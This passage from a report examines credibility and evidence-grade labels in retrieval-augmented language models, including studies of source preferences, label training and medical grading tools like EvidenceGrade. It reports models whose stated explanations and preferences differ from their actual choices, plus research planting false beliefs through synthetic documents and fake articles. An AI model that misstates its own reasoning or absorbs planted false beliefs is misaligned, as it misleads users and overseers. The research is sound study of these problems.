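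$$D_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}), \qquad \text{credibility}_i = \frac{1}{D_i}$$

$D_i$ is the estimated squared distance between document $i$ and the ideal document, and each $\delta$ is the average squared distance between two real documents. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.2 between documents 1 and 2, and 0.6 between document 3 and each of the others. Then $D$ is 0.1 for documents 1 and 2 and 0.5 for document 3, so documents 1 and 2 each get a credibility of 10 and document 3 gets 2.

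CrEst can put the resulting labels in the prompt or use the scores to change how strongly the model attends to each document. Labels in the prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 59.7% to 64.3%, and changing its attention raised it to 61.4%. Results for other models were less consistent. With labels in the prompt, Gemma 7B gained more than 20 percentage points on one set of questions and lost four on another. The prompt version also runs the model several times, using labels from different embedding models, and keeps the most typical answer. Some of its gains may come from this selection rather than from the labels.

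Agreement between documents is a risky measure of their credibility. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give bad documents high scores when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable. Even when most are sound, two documents can be close in meaning without agreeing. An embedding model might place the Cochrane review of zinc close to Hemilä and Chalker's critique of it, because both discuss the same trials in similar language.

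Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, also cross-check sources against one another, but their system, RA-RAG, uses the result to estimate each source's reliability and weight its vote on the answer. In a simple version of such a vote, a source rated 0.9 would outvote two agreeing sources rated 0.4 each. The vote happens outside the language model, so the model can't ignore the ratings. Hwang and colleagues measured accuracy and compared their reliability estimates with the true values, but did not test whether the final answers were well calibrated.

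The simplest approach gives each type of source a fixed weight. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a hand-picked weight: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for governments, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.45 and rank below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.6, which would score 0.57.

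When 120 health documents were weighted by source type, the share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 0.48 to 0.72, though there were only ten test questions and no significance test. Ten of the documents contained deliberately false medical claims. Their share of the top results fell only from 32% to 28%, even though every one carried a low-rated source type. Forged labels would defeat the method more easily. Weights by source type also can't separate good research from bad within the same type. For example, the withdrawn Cochrane review of zinc would get the same weight, 0.95, as the review that replaced it.

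Here is how these methods compare with DoublyCal and with CalibRAG, the text system whose forecaster predicts whether a document will lead to a right answer:

| Method | What it rates | How it uses the rating | Did the researchers measure calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoublyCal | Paths in a graph | In the prompt | Yes |
| CalibRAG | Documents | To choose a document and state a confidence | Yes |
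| Credibility-aware generation (Pan) | Documents | In the prompt, after training | No, only answer quality |
| CrEst | Documents | In the prompt or through attention | No, only answer and citation quality |
| RA-RAG | Sources | In a weighted vote | No, only accuracy and the reliability estimates |
| Source-aware reranking | Types of source | To rank documents | No, only ranking |

The two methods tested for calibration both train their ratings to predict whether an answer will be right. Jang and colleagues also let the user set how cautious or exploratory to be, and the forecaster adjusts its prediction to match. The other four methods may well improve calibration too, since a system that avoids bad documents should make fewer confident mistakes. But retrieval can raise both accuracy and overconfidence, so their results don't show whether calibration improved.

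### Why a model can read a label without using it

A label in a prompt helps only if it changes what the model writes. Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied a closely related problem in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They tested whether models act on their own judgement of a suggested answer, using more than ten million trials with twelve models in eight subjects ranging from arithmetic to molecular biology. In separate trials, they measured whether a model could find the right answer alone, whether it could tell that a suggested answer was wrong, and whether it adopted the suggestion anyway.

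Models often adopted a suggested answer even when they could tell it was wrong. In logic puzzles, where a valid answer had to satisfy a set of rules, models that had correctly rejected a suggestion went on to adopt it 93–100% of the time. In scientific problems, the rate reached 99.4%.

Kawada and Kellis describe the process with a formula. If $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before seeing the suggestion, the probability afterwards is:

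$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{w}\,\exp(\phi(y))$$

The exponent $w$ is the weight the model gives to its prior. The term $\phi(y)$ is the effect of the new evidence, and it is zero for every answer except the suggested one. A model that updated by Bayes' rule would have $w = 1$. On arithmetic problems, measured values of $w$ ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their priors.

For example, suppose a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, and a faulty calculator reports 137. The right answer is 127. Suppose the model originally considered 127 nine times as likely as 137, and the report multiplies the odds of 137 by four. With a $w$ of 1, the odds would be 9 to 4 in favour of 127, or a probability of 69%. With a $w$ of 0.4, the model's original odds shrink from 9 to about 2.4. The final odds are then 2.4 to 4, which gives 127 a probability of only 38%, so the model switches to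 the wrong answer. (The odds are invented, but the weight is within the measured range.)

Cues about the source also changed how far a suggestion moved the model, regardless of its own assessment of the answer. On the arithmetic problems, models gave more weight to their earlier judgement when a user proposed a value than when a tool reported the same value. A label can therefore influence a model without making it examine the claim more carefully. A model might accept a claim because of a trusted label, even if it could have recognised the claim as false.

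The researchers also looked inside some of the models. In a Llama model, they found a signal that tracked whether the suggestion was valid, but strengthening or weakening it left the answer almost unchanged. In a Gemma model, changing the equivalent signal did change the answer. Some models seem to form a judgement but hardly use it when producing an answer. Their explanations are also unreliable, because when the researchers altered a model's answer, its stated verdict sometimes changed to match.

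Kawada and Kellis tested suggested answers, not evidence grades, so their results apply only indirectly to labels. The models could also check the answers to their problems by reasoning, but reasoning alone can't establish whether zinc works. Still, there could be a similar gap between reading a grade and using it. An assistant might correctly report that the evidence on zinc is "low certainty" when asked, yet write "zinc shortens colds" in its next answer.

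This may help explain why DoublyCal's labels worked in an ordinary prompt while Pan and colleagues' labels gave mixed results. DoublyCal's main model had to state a probability, and on WebQSP the labels changed its confidence but barely changed its answers. Pan and colleagues needed the labels to make the model reject an answer that several fake articles supported, which may be harder than changing its stated confidence.

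### Which sources do models already favour?

A label's effect also depends on which kinds of source a model already prefers. *Whose Facts Win?* tested these preferences by giving 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organisation. It measured how much attributing the tables to different invented sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured governments most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

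That order is often sensible, but repetition could reverse it. When the researchers showed the models a social media user's table twice, every model favoured it over the government's table, even though the second copy added no evidence. When a single table named two social media users as its sources, models still favoured the government's. Repeating one source's table shifted the models' preferences by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with about six for naming a second source without repeating the table.

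This is a problem for any system that puts labels in a prompt, because search results often repeat one another. If four websites copy the same press release about zinc, a "low credibility" label on each may not offset the effect of reading the claim four times. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would be more dependable, although in real documents it is hard to tell copies from independent reports that happen to agree.

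Even with "can't be answered" as a third option, most models picked one of the two conflicting values most of the time, and adding the sources made little difference. The experiment used invented facts and allowed no step-by-step reasoning, so current assistants may handle real conflicts better.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences for real sources when twelve models were given matching articles under different source names and asked which was better. Some preferences made sense, such as choosing papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health but only 19% when it was computer vision. Others were odd, such as treating "established in" a certain year differently from the equivalent age in years. GPT-4.1 Nano also chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the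 time under its full name but 53% under its social media handle.

Khan and colleagues then used coverage of 3,855 real news events, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names while leaving the articles alone noticeably changed which articles the models chose. According to *Whose Facts Win?*, Dai and colleagues had reported in 2025 that political bias also strongly affects which news sources models cite.

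Asking a model about its preferences is a poor way to discover them. In the study by Khan and colleagues, models often chose different sources from those they said they preferred. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, appeared to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles. *Whose Facts Win?* compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases, and in 38 of them the model significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when answering. This is another reason to test evidence grades by changing them, and researchers should use the finished system's exact wording when they do.

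Telling models not to favour any news source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. But when Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price when choosing among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. Telling it to prioritise speed had a similar effect. Models may be better at following a named factor than ignoring a habit the prompt doesn't name, so "base your confidence on the evidence grade" is probably a better instruction than "don't be swayed by the source".

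## Can models be trained to use provenance and grades?

Training can teach a model to cite sources and to admit when it lacks evidence, but the main experiments have not tested whether it can teach a model how much confidence a "low" grade deserves. Training a model to do this is promising because prompts alone often fail. For example, Pan and colleagues' credibility labels worked much better after training. DoublyCal also uses training, in its case to teach a small model to write its labels.

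Developers can introduce labels at three points in training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and each document can have a label beside it. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, which can include labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a program scores them. This score, called the reward, can depend on how well the model used its evidence.

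### Labels on pretraining documents

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) taught a model to name the document from which it learned a fact. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 synthetic documents, each of which mixed facts about several invented people. One document says that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams, and its identifier, `bro-goo-aus-joh`, comes from the surnames in it. The researchers then used half of the documents to fine-tune the model to answer questions and add the identifier, and tested it on the other half.

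When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite the documents in the test half, perhaps because it had linked the identifier to the whole document instead of to each fact. When the identifier was repeated after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47% of the questions it answered correctly, and its answers improved from 81% correct to 89%. But repetition added about 80% more text to the training data and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Putting the identifier once at the end also worked, with less added text, when the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

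Training models to cite real documents is harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented articles, and identified each document by its title. When the title was simply added to each chunk of text, only 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct for the scientific papers, and the same for the invented articles. Repeating the title after each fact barely helped.

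Practice at using the titles did help. The researchers generated some questions that named a document and asked about its contents, and others that required an answer with the titles of its sources. Citation precision rose to 32.6% for the papers and 24.4% for the invented articles. This took seven times as much generated text as the original collection contained. Extra repetition without the practice made the model far better at naming a document from its full text (from 27% to 75%) but slightly worse at naming the source of its own answers (from 7.8% to 6.0%), so memorising a label and using it are evidently different skills.

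The model had probably learned links between facts and sources rather than guessing titles from the topic of the question. Huang and colleagues tested this by checking how closely each title resembled the answer. Precision was 56% when the right title was among the closest matches. It was still about 40% when many other titles were closer, which guessing from the topic can't explain.

Neither team measured calibration, and a model can be overconfident even when it cites the right source. Khalifa and colleagues also gave each fact exactly one source, so their model never had to choose between sources that disagreed.

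Metadata conditioning trains a model on documents with their source placed in front. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put a web address such as en.wikipedia.org before each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out so that the finished model would also work without one. The model was trained to predict the document but not the address. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

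When the researchers replaced each address with a random string, the average was again 56.7%, so the model didn't need to know what the addresses meant. It may still have learned from the text that some sites are more informative than others, because a random string could still group the documents from one site together.

The addresses also let users steer the finished model. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model seems to have learned what kind of text to expect from each site. Judging evidence is a different task, because a careful reader who sees a claim on 4chan should doubt the claim, not give worse answers. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the model's stated confidence changed.

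### Labels on fine-tuning examples

Labels can affect how much a model believes what it reads in training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with made-up aliases for famous people. Each definition of an alias began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings, shown here as A and B:

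| Step | Tag A (reliable) | Tag B (unreliable) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: definitions | A xyz Cleopatra | B abc Socrates |
| Stage 1: questions with answers | What did xyz do? Queen. | Where did abc live? The UK. |
| Stage 2: new definitions only | A bgn Darwin | B qwe Curie |
| Test | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

In the first stage, the answers always matched the definitions with tag A and never those with tag B. For instance, an alias defined as Socrates under tag B might have an answer saying that he lived in the UK. The second stage introduced new aliases without any questions, so the tags were the only clue to which definitions were reliable. A model with 2.8 billion parameters then answered more questions correctly about aliases defined with tag A, such as "bgn", than about those defined with tag B, such as "qwe". The difference was small but appeared across 20 runs with different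 tags and names. Since the tags had no inherent meaning, the model must have learned from the first stage to absorb more from one source than from the other.

A label that is usually right can also mislead. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags correct for only 95% of the aliases in the first stage, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag.

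When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. It may have learned to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one, although it did better with the reliable tag when the researchers combined the two stages.

An assistant would also need to retain the label. The researchers searched the model's internal activity for a trace of the tag that had introduced an alias. With the word order shown above, they found none while the model answered questions about that alias. The tag had apparently influenced what the model learned but was not retained. A model like this might be less likely to repeat a badly sourced claim about zinc, but a reader couldn't use it to find out that the source was bad.

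### When warnings fail

A model can also learn a claim from a document that warns against it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on synthetic documents containing false claims. In one version, each document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models easily recognised such documents as false when asked directly, but training on them still changed what the models believed. Clear signs of falsehood weakened the effect only for the most outlandish claims.

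*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar failure with insecure code. A model trained on examples marked "DO NOT USE" wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings. The difference was not statistically significant, though a small benefit from the warnings remains possible. Every output from the model trained with warnings also included the warning, because the model had learned from its training data that insecure code follows the words "DO NOT USE".

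Tags probably worked for Krasheninnikov's team, while plain English warnings failed here, because the team's first stage included questions that the model could answer better by using one tag's definitions and ignoring the other's. A warning at the top of a document gives the model no such practice. One variation in *Believe It or Not* fits this explanation. When the researchers also trained the model to pretend that the documents were true, it no longer absorbed the claims. The tags didn't fully work either. The tagged model still absorbed some of the unreliable definitions, and it did slightly worse on those aliases than on aliases with no definition.

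Training a model to trust a label carries the opposite risk. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept statements that appear inside a special tag. The researchers measured an internal signal that rises when a model reads something false. Training reduced this signal for false statements from 1.46 to almost zero inside the tag and from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34 outside it, so the models had become less sensitive to falsehood in general. The trained models stuck to a false fact in 47–55% of conversations that challenged it, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A model trained to defer to "high certainty" labels might similarly fail to detect when a labelled claim is wrong.

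Developers should be careful about adding disputed claims to training data, even with accurate labels. A document containing "zinc prevents colds (disputed)" could teach a model that zinc prevents colds. Keeping such claims in a collection that the model searches is probably safer, because the label stays next to the claim and someone can correct either one.

### Rewards for showing the evidence

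Reinforcement learning can give a model the practice that a warning lacks, because its score depends on what it does with the evidence. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to follow each sentence of an answer with the source sentences behind it and a label for how it used them:

- Quotation: the answer copies the source's wording or stays very close to it.
- Compression: the answer condenses one or more source sentences.
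- Inference: the answer draws a conclusion that the sources support but do not state.

The training and test data comprise 22,634 questions with source documents and labelled answers. GPT-4o proposed the labels, and human annotators checked them. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples. They then used another 5,300 or so for reinforcement learning with a two-part reward:

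$$R = \alpha R_{\text{sim}} + \beta R_{\text{prov}}$$

Here $R_{\text{sim}}$ measures how closely the answer's wording matches a reference answer, $R_{\text{prov}}$ measures how well its citations match, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them. The citation score is F1, which accounts for both wrong and missing citations. A citation counts as right only if the document, the sentence and the label all match. If the reference gives two citations for a sentence and the model gives two, one of them right, the F1 is 0.5.

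The finished model had an average F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.33 for Qwen3-8B without training and 0.45 for the best of the other 13 models. Nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning, which raised F1 to 0.50 before any reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the wording during reinforcement learning lowered F1 to 0.25, so the model lost much of what it had learned about citing. Rewarding only the citations raised F1 to 0.60 but made the answers worse.

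An AI judge also scored each type of label from 0 to 5:

| Label | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GenProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 3.42 | 4.33 | 4.43 |
| Compression | 0.66 | 1.09 | 2.45 |
| Inference | 0.47 | 0.19 | 1.40 |

Inference was the hardest type for all three models. This matters because readers need the most help with inferences, while a quotation is easy to check against its source. But the scores probably overstate the problem. The judge had to give zero for any label that was in the reference but not in the model's answer, so a model that found the right sentence but labeled an inference as a compression could still score zero for inference. Finding the right document was much easier, with an F1 of 0.92 when the researchers ignored sentences and labels.

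Wei and colleagues did not measure confidence, and their labels describe how an answer uses a source but do not rate the source itself. A faithful quotation would earn the same reward whether it came from a badly run zinc trial or a good one.

### Rewards for admitting that evidence is missing

A model also needs to recognise when its sources don't answer the question. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the graph-based GRACE described earlier, trained models to do this. The researchers used several search methods to retrieve passages for each question. They made sure that half of the resulting examples included the passage with the answer, and in the other half they replaced it with distracting passages.

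The model had to either quote its evidence or state that it was relying on memory, and then answer. Its reward depended on how far it got:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong decision about whether the evidence is sufficient | 0.5 |
| Correctly says that the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly says that it is sufficient | 1.5, plus a bonus for how well the quoted evidence and the answer match the references |

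When the evidence was insufficient, the model could still answer from memory but got no credit for doing so. "Abstaining" here therefore means warning the reader, whether or not the model also answers.

This table compares ways of preparing the same model, Qwen3-4B, for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage. ARENA and TrustAlign are earlier training methods. The last column averages the other two.

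| Method | Right answer when evidence is present | Warning when it is missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 90% | 61% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning on the GRACE data | 84% | 44% | 64% |
| ARENA | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| TrustAlign | 11% | 97% | 54% |
| GRACE | 92% | 66% | 79% |

According to Zhao and colleagues, ARENA's reward makes no allowance for missing evidence, so its models learn to answer even without it. TrustAlign produced a model that almost always declined to answer. GRACE avoided both extremes with only 2,000 training questions, although it beat a simple prompt by just four percentage points. It helped more on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, where the model flagged 75% of missing evidence, up from 42%, but correctly answered 74% of answerable questions, down from 79%.

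The gain on HotpotQA depended on training with questions from the same set. A model trained on QASPER and tested on HotpotQA averaged 75.1%, while the untrained model with three examples averaged 75.2%. With a stronger search method, the trained model was almost three points worse. The three examples came from HotpotQA, which gave the untrained model a small advantage. Even so, the training seems to have taught the model to judge evidence in one kind of question more than a general skill.

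### Would a model trained this way weigh evidence?

GRACE comes closest to teaching a model to judge evidence, but the model learns to judge only whether the evidence contains an answer. The withdrawn Cochrane review contains a clear answer about zinc, so a model trained with GRACE's reward should call it sufficient. To learn to weigh evidence, a model would need a reward that depends on how often evidence of similar quality turns out to be right.

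Such a reward is easy to design. Researchers could show a model a medical claim with the grade it had at the time, ask for the probability that later trials will confirm it, and subtract the squared error (the Brier score) from the reward. Suppose that 60% of low-graded claims hold up. A model that assigned 95% to each would have an average squared error of 0.36, while one that assigned 60% would have 0.24. To score well, the model would have to learn how often low-graded claims hold up.

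It is harder to check that the model has learned more than a number for each grade word. Researchers could train it on GRADE ratings and test it on the climate panel's scale, or give it a weak study labeled "high" and see whether its confidence follows the study or the label. Earlier results suggest that models may struggle with both tests. Tayebi Arasteh's readout of evidence strength failed when applied to a new grading system, and in Krasheninnikov's experiment the model followed a usually reliable tag even when the tag was wrong.

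Data would also be scarce. GRACE used 2,000 questions with known answers, whereas Gartlehner and colleagues' study of whether graded medical findings held up covered only 160 bodies of evidence. Researchers could collect more from old versions of systematic reviews, but they would have to exclude outcomes that the model had already seen in pretraining.

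## Who assigns the labels, and what happens when they are wrong?

Experts can't grade every claim that an assistant might make. OpenEvidence (2026), which runs an AI search engine for clinicians, points out that formal graded reviews such as Cochrane's exist for only a fraction of the questions that come up in practice. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Bobrovitz, 2025) describes software called otto-SR that reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews in two days, a job that would traditionally take about twelve years of work. The new analyses made results statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in another, so automated reviewing can already change which label a claim should have.

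### EvidenceGrade and AskTrip

In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which assigns a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. More than 690,000 US physicians were using the company's search engine by then, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*.

Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, described the process to Fierce Healthcare. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores each retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. To reach a grade, a model weighs the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are across papers, and how directly they apply to the question.

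| Grade | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|
| A | The best designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews or well-run prospective cohorts, or a current guideline with a strong recommendation |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as small samples or observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limitations |
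| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

OpenEvidence says the feature builds on GRADE, but the two differ in three ways. GRADE rates each outcome separately, while EvidenceGrade gives one letter to all the evidence behind an answer. For zinc, one letter can't reflect both the low rating for the length of colds and the moderate rating for side effects. An A also depends on what research was possible, so a good cohort study might earn one if nobody could run a randomised trial on the question. GRADE would normally start that study at "low". Finally, a guideline's strong recommendation can count towards an A, whereas GRADE rates recommendations and evidence in separate steps.

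The letters may also confuse doctors who know the US Preventive Services Task Force's grades. The Task Force gives a D when it is fairly sure that a service does no good or does harm. In EvidenceGrade, a D means there is hardly any evidence.

The grade EvidenceGrade would give the claim that zinc shortens colds is hard to predict. It could be an A, because the 2024 Cochrane review is a rigorous systematic review of randomised trials, or a C, because those trials have several serious limitations. The result depends on whether the model gives more weight to the type of paper or to its contents.

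iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* lists further compromises, which it attributes to OpenEvidence's own account of building the feature. For example, an automated search may miss studies, especially negative ones. iatroX sells a competing product, so it has a reason to dwell on such problems, but it also calls the feature "a genuinely interesting usability innovation".

No independent validation of EvidenceGrade seems to have appeared yet. iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* sets out a reasonable test, in which several reviewers trained in GRADE would grade the same questions, outcome by outcome. The test should include difficult cases, such as a pooled analysis of weak trials or a rare side effect. The closest existing work is *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which examined all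 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. It did not test the grades or check whether the cited papers supported the answers.

Trip Database, a search service for medical evidence, announced its AskTrip Answer Score in April 2026 while still testing it. The score has two parts, each rated from 1 to 3. Evidence Strength depends on the type of study, consistency and directness, with deductions for poor methods. Answer Quality depends on whether the answer addresses the question, uses the evidence faithfully and draws conclusions of the right strength.

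Trip's example question is whether 10% salicylic acid in soft paraffin is the same as petroleum jelly. The search found almost no direct evidence, so Evidence Strength is 1. The answer explained what salicylic acid does and stated that nobody had compared the two directly, so Answer Quality is 3.

Separate scores suit the zinc claim well. "Zinc may shorten colds by about two days, but the evidence is weak" and "zinc shortens colds" rest on the same evidence, so they should get the same Evidence Strength score. Only the second overstates that evidence, so it should get a lower Answer Quality score. A single letter grade for the evidence would not distinguish the two. However, Trip's announcement gives no test results, so it is unclear how reliably the Answer Quality score detects this kind of overstatement.

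### How accurate are automated grades?

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared a program called URSE, which uses a simplified version of GRADE, with human ratings of the evidence in 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE agreed with the human raters 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 34% agreement. Hartling and colleagues reported two kappas for agreement between experienced human reviewers, and the higher was also 0.44, though the reviews and rating procedures were different.

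URSE's accuracy was 0.97 for imprecision and 0.73 for risk of bias, even though Hartling's reviewers agreed least on imprecision. The program did well on imprecision because it measured it only by the number of participants. This avoids choosing a threshold for an important effect, a choice that can change the grade.

Assessing risk of bias is hard for language models too. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ChatGPT-o3's ratings with those of an expert panel and those in the original reviews. Median kappa was 0.33 between the model and the panel, 0.28 between the original reviews and the panel, and 0.14 between the model and the original reviews. The model agreed with the panel about as well as the original reviewers did, but agreement was low in all three comparisons.

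*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* tested four models on two versions of the standard checklist. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on the older version and from 0.06 to 0.13 on the newer one. ChatGPT-o3 had the lowest score on the newer version, so its result in the other study may not carry over to different trials and reviewers.

Models do much better when the questions are simple. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a model answered yes-or-no questions about the methods of systematic reviews, with accuracy above 80% and kappa above 0.60 on every item. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) found a similar split in a checklist for how well observational studies report their methods. Models and human reviewers agreed completely on standard formatting items, but Gemini 3 Pro and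 the senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict on whether papers dealt properly with patients who dropped out. Missing patients, unlike formatting, can reverse a study's result, so high average agreement can hide the errors that matter most.

One way to use such models is to send only the difficult cases to people. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system for writing clinical guidelines in which two AI agents independently rate the certainty of each outcome, and experts decide when the ratings differ. This saves work, but the experts don't see cases where both agents make the same mistake. The agents also rate only four of GRADE's five domains, leaving out publication bias, which is hard for them to assess because they can't read unpublished studies.

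Poor agreement among experts also makes "expert-level" a weaker claim than it sounds. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* counted a model as expert-level if adding its answers to the experts' did not lower the overall agreement. On multiple-choice questions, agreement among the experts was only 0.34 on a scale similar to kappa, and when agreement is that low, a model can meet the standard without being accurate.

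Newer systems have the same limit. In November 2026, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* compared an automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 judgements about the answers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the hardest judgement, whether an answer had applied its evidence correctly, the grader's kappa was 0.70 and the individual physicians' ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The paper cautions against concluding that the grader is better than the physicians, because few answers met the criteria and the right judgement was often ambiguous.

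A program has to extract a claim and its numbers from a paper before it can grade the claim. The measured error rate for this step depends heavily on who checks the results. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, two people checked results that older models had extracted from trials. They agreed on whether an entry was wrong for 76% of the entries from ChatGPT-4o, 85% of those from Claude 3 Sonnet and 87% of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 24% disagreement, as for ChatGPT-4o, one checker could report an error rate of 5% and the other 29%.

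### Citations that don't support the claim

A correct grade does little good if the answer misrepresents the graded paper. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when assistants search the web. They gave ten models from five companies 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They then downloaded every cited page they could, which left 761,495 citations to check.

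An AI judge scored each citation on whether the sentence reflected the page faithfully, whether that type of source suited the subject, and whether the page's purpose fitted the question. An advertisement cited for a factual question, for example, would fail the third test. The judge found that 30.6% of citations distorted their source, 27.1% used an unsuitable type of source, and 5.1% used a page with the wrong purpose. Together with the other shares that Seo and colleagues report, these figures imply that only about 47% of citations passed all three tests.

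The models that cited the best sources did not represent them most accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations came from unsuitable sources, but 42.3% distorted what the source said. Claude Haiku distorted only 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable, and it often cited blogs. These models are no longer current, but the pattern matters for labeling sources, because a program that graded only the cited pages would give GPT-5 excellent grades and make claims that the pages don't support look more credible.

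Seo and colleagues call their failure rates conservative because the pages they could not download were mostly forums, which are often unsuitable sources. This argument is good for suitability but less convincing for faithfulness, because a model may have read text that the researchers' download missed, and the judge would then wrongly call the claim fabricated. The judge itself seems fairly sound, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority view of three human annotators.

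Like other ratings by source type, the suitability score can't separate good research papers from bad ones. An evidence grade could, but a program would still have to check the sentence against the paper.

### Labels that are out of date

A correct label can become wrong later, most clearly when a paper is retracted. Librarians at Quinnipiac University write in a library guide that they don't know whether OpenEvidence's collection contains retracted papers. If it does, a retracted trial could still contribute to an answer's evidence grade of A.

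A program can easily check whether a journal has retracted the cited paper if the record includes an identifier, but it also needs to check the studies that the paper relies on. The Cochrane estimate that zinc shortens colds by 2.37 days comes from eight trials. If a journal retracted one of them, a program that checked only the review would find nothing wrong until someone revised the review. The record would need to list the trials as well, so that a retraction could trigger a new calculation and a new grade.

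Grades also become outdated without any retraction. Tayebi Arasteh's dataset deliberately kept the old grades of 395 medical practices that later trials overturned. A collection of graded claims that nobody updated would end up in the same state by accident, and an assistant would cite strong evidence for practices that doctors have abandoned. Each grade should therefore have a date, and a program should lower the grade or flag it for review once newer evidence appears.

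### One trial counted several times

Suppose the odds that a treatment works are even, and a trial's result is three times as likely if it works as if it doesn't. The odds become three to one, a probability of 0.75. Now suppose that an assistant retrieves a journal article, a conference abstract and a press release about that trial, and treats them as three independent trials. It multiplies the odds by three each time:

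$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27, \qquad \frac{27}{27 + 1} \approx 0.96$$

The assistant has gone from fairly confident to almost certain without learning anything new.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice by accident. As iatroX notes, several papers may analyse the same group of patients, and an answer may cite both a pooled analysis and some of the trials it includes. Some of the structured formats described earlier make this mistake more likely because they count papers or sentences. In the rare-disease graph HEG-TKG, for example, a claim could rise from bronze to silver because two papers supported it.

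Language models don't simply multiply, but they don't solve the problem either. In the formula from Kawada and Kellis, a model gives too little weight to what it already believed. When messages arrive in sequence, each one therefore shrinks the effect of those before it. If the weight is 0.4, which is within the range they measured, three messages that would each triple even odds give:

$$3^{\,1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2} = 3^{1.56} \approx 5.5$$

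Those odds are a probability of about 0.85. In its basic form, the formula has no term for whether the messages share a source, so it gives the same figure for copies as for independent trials:

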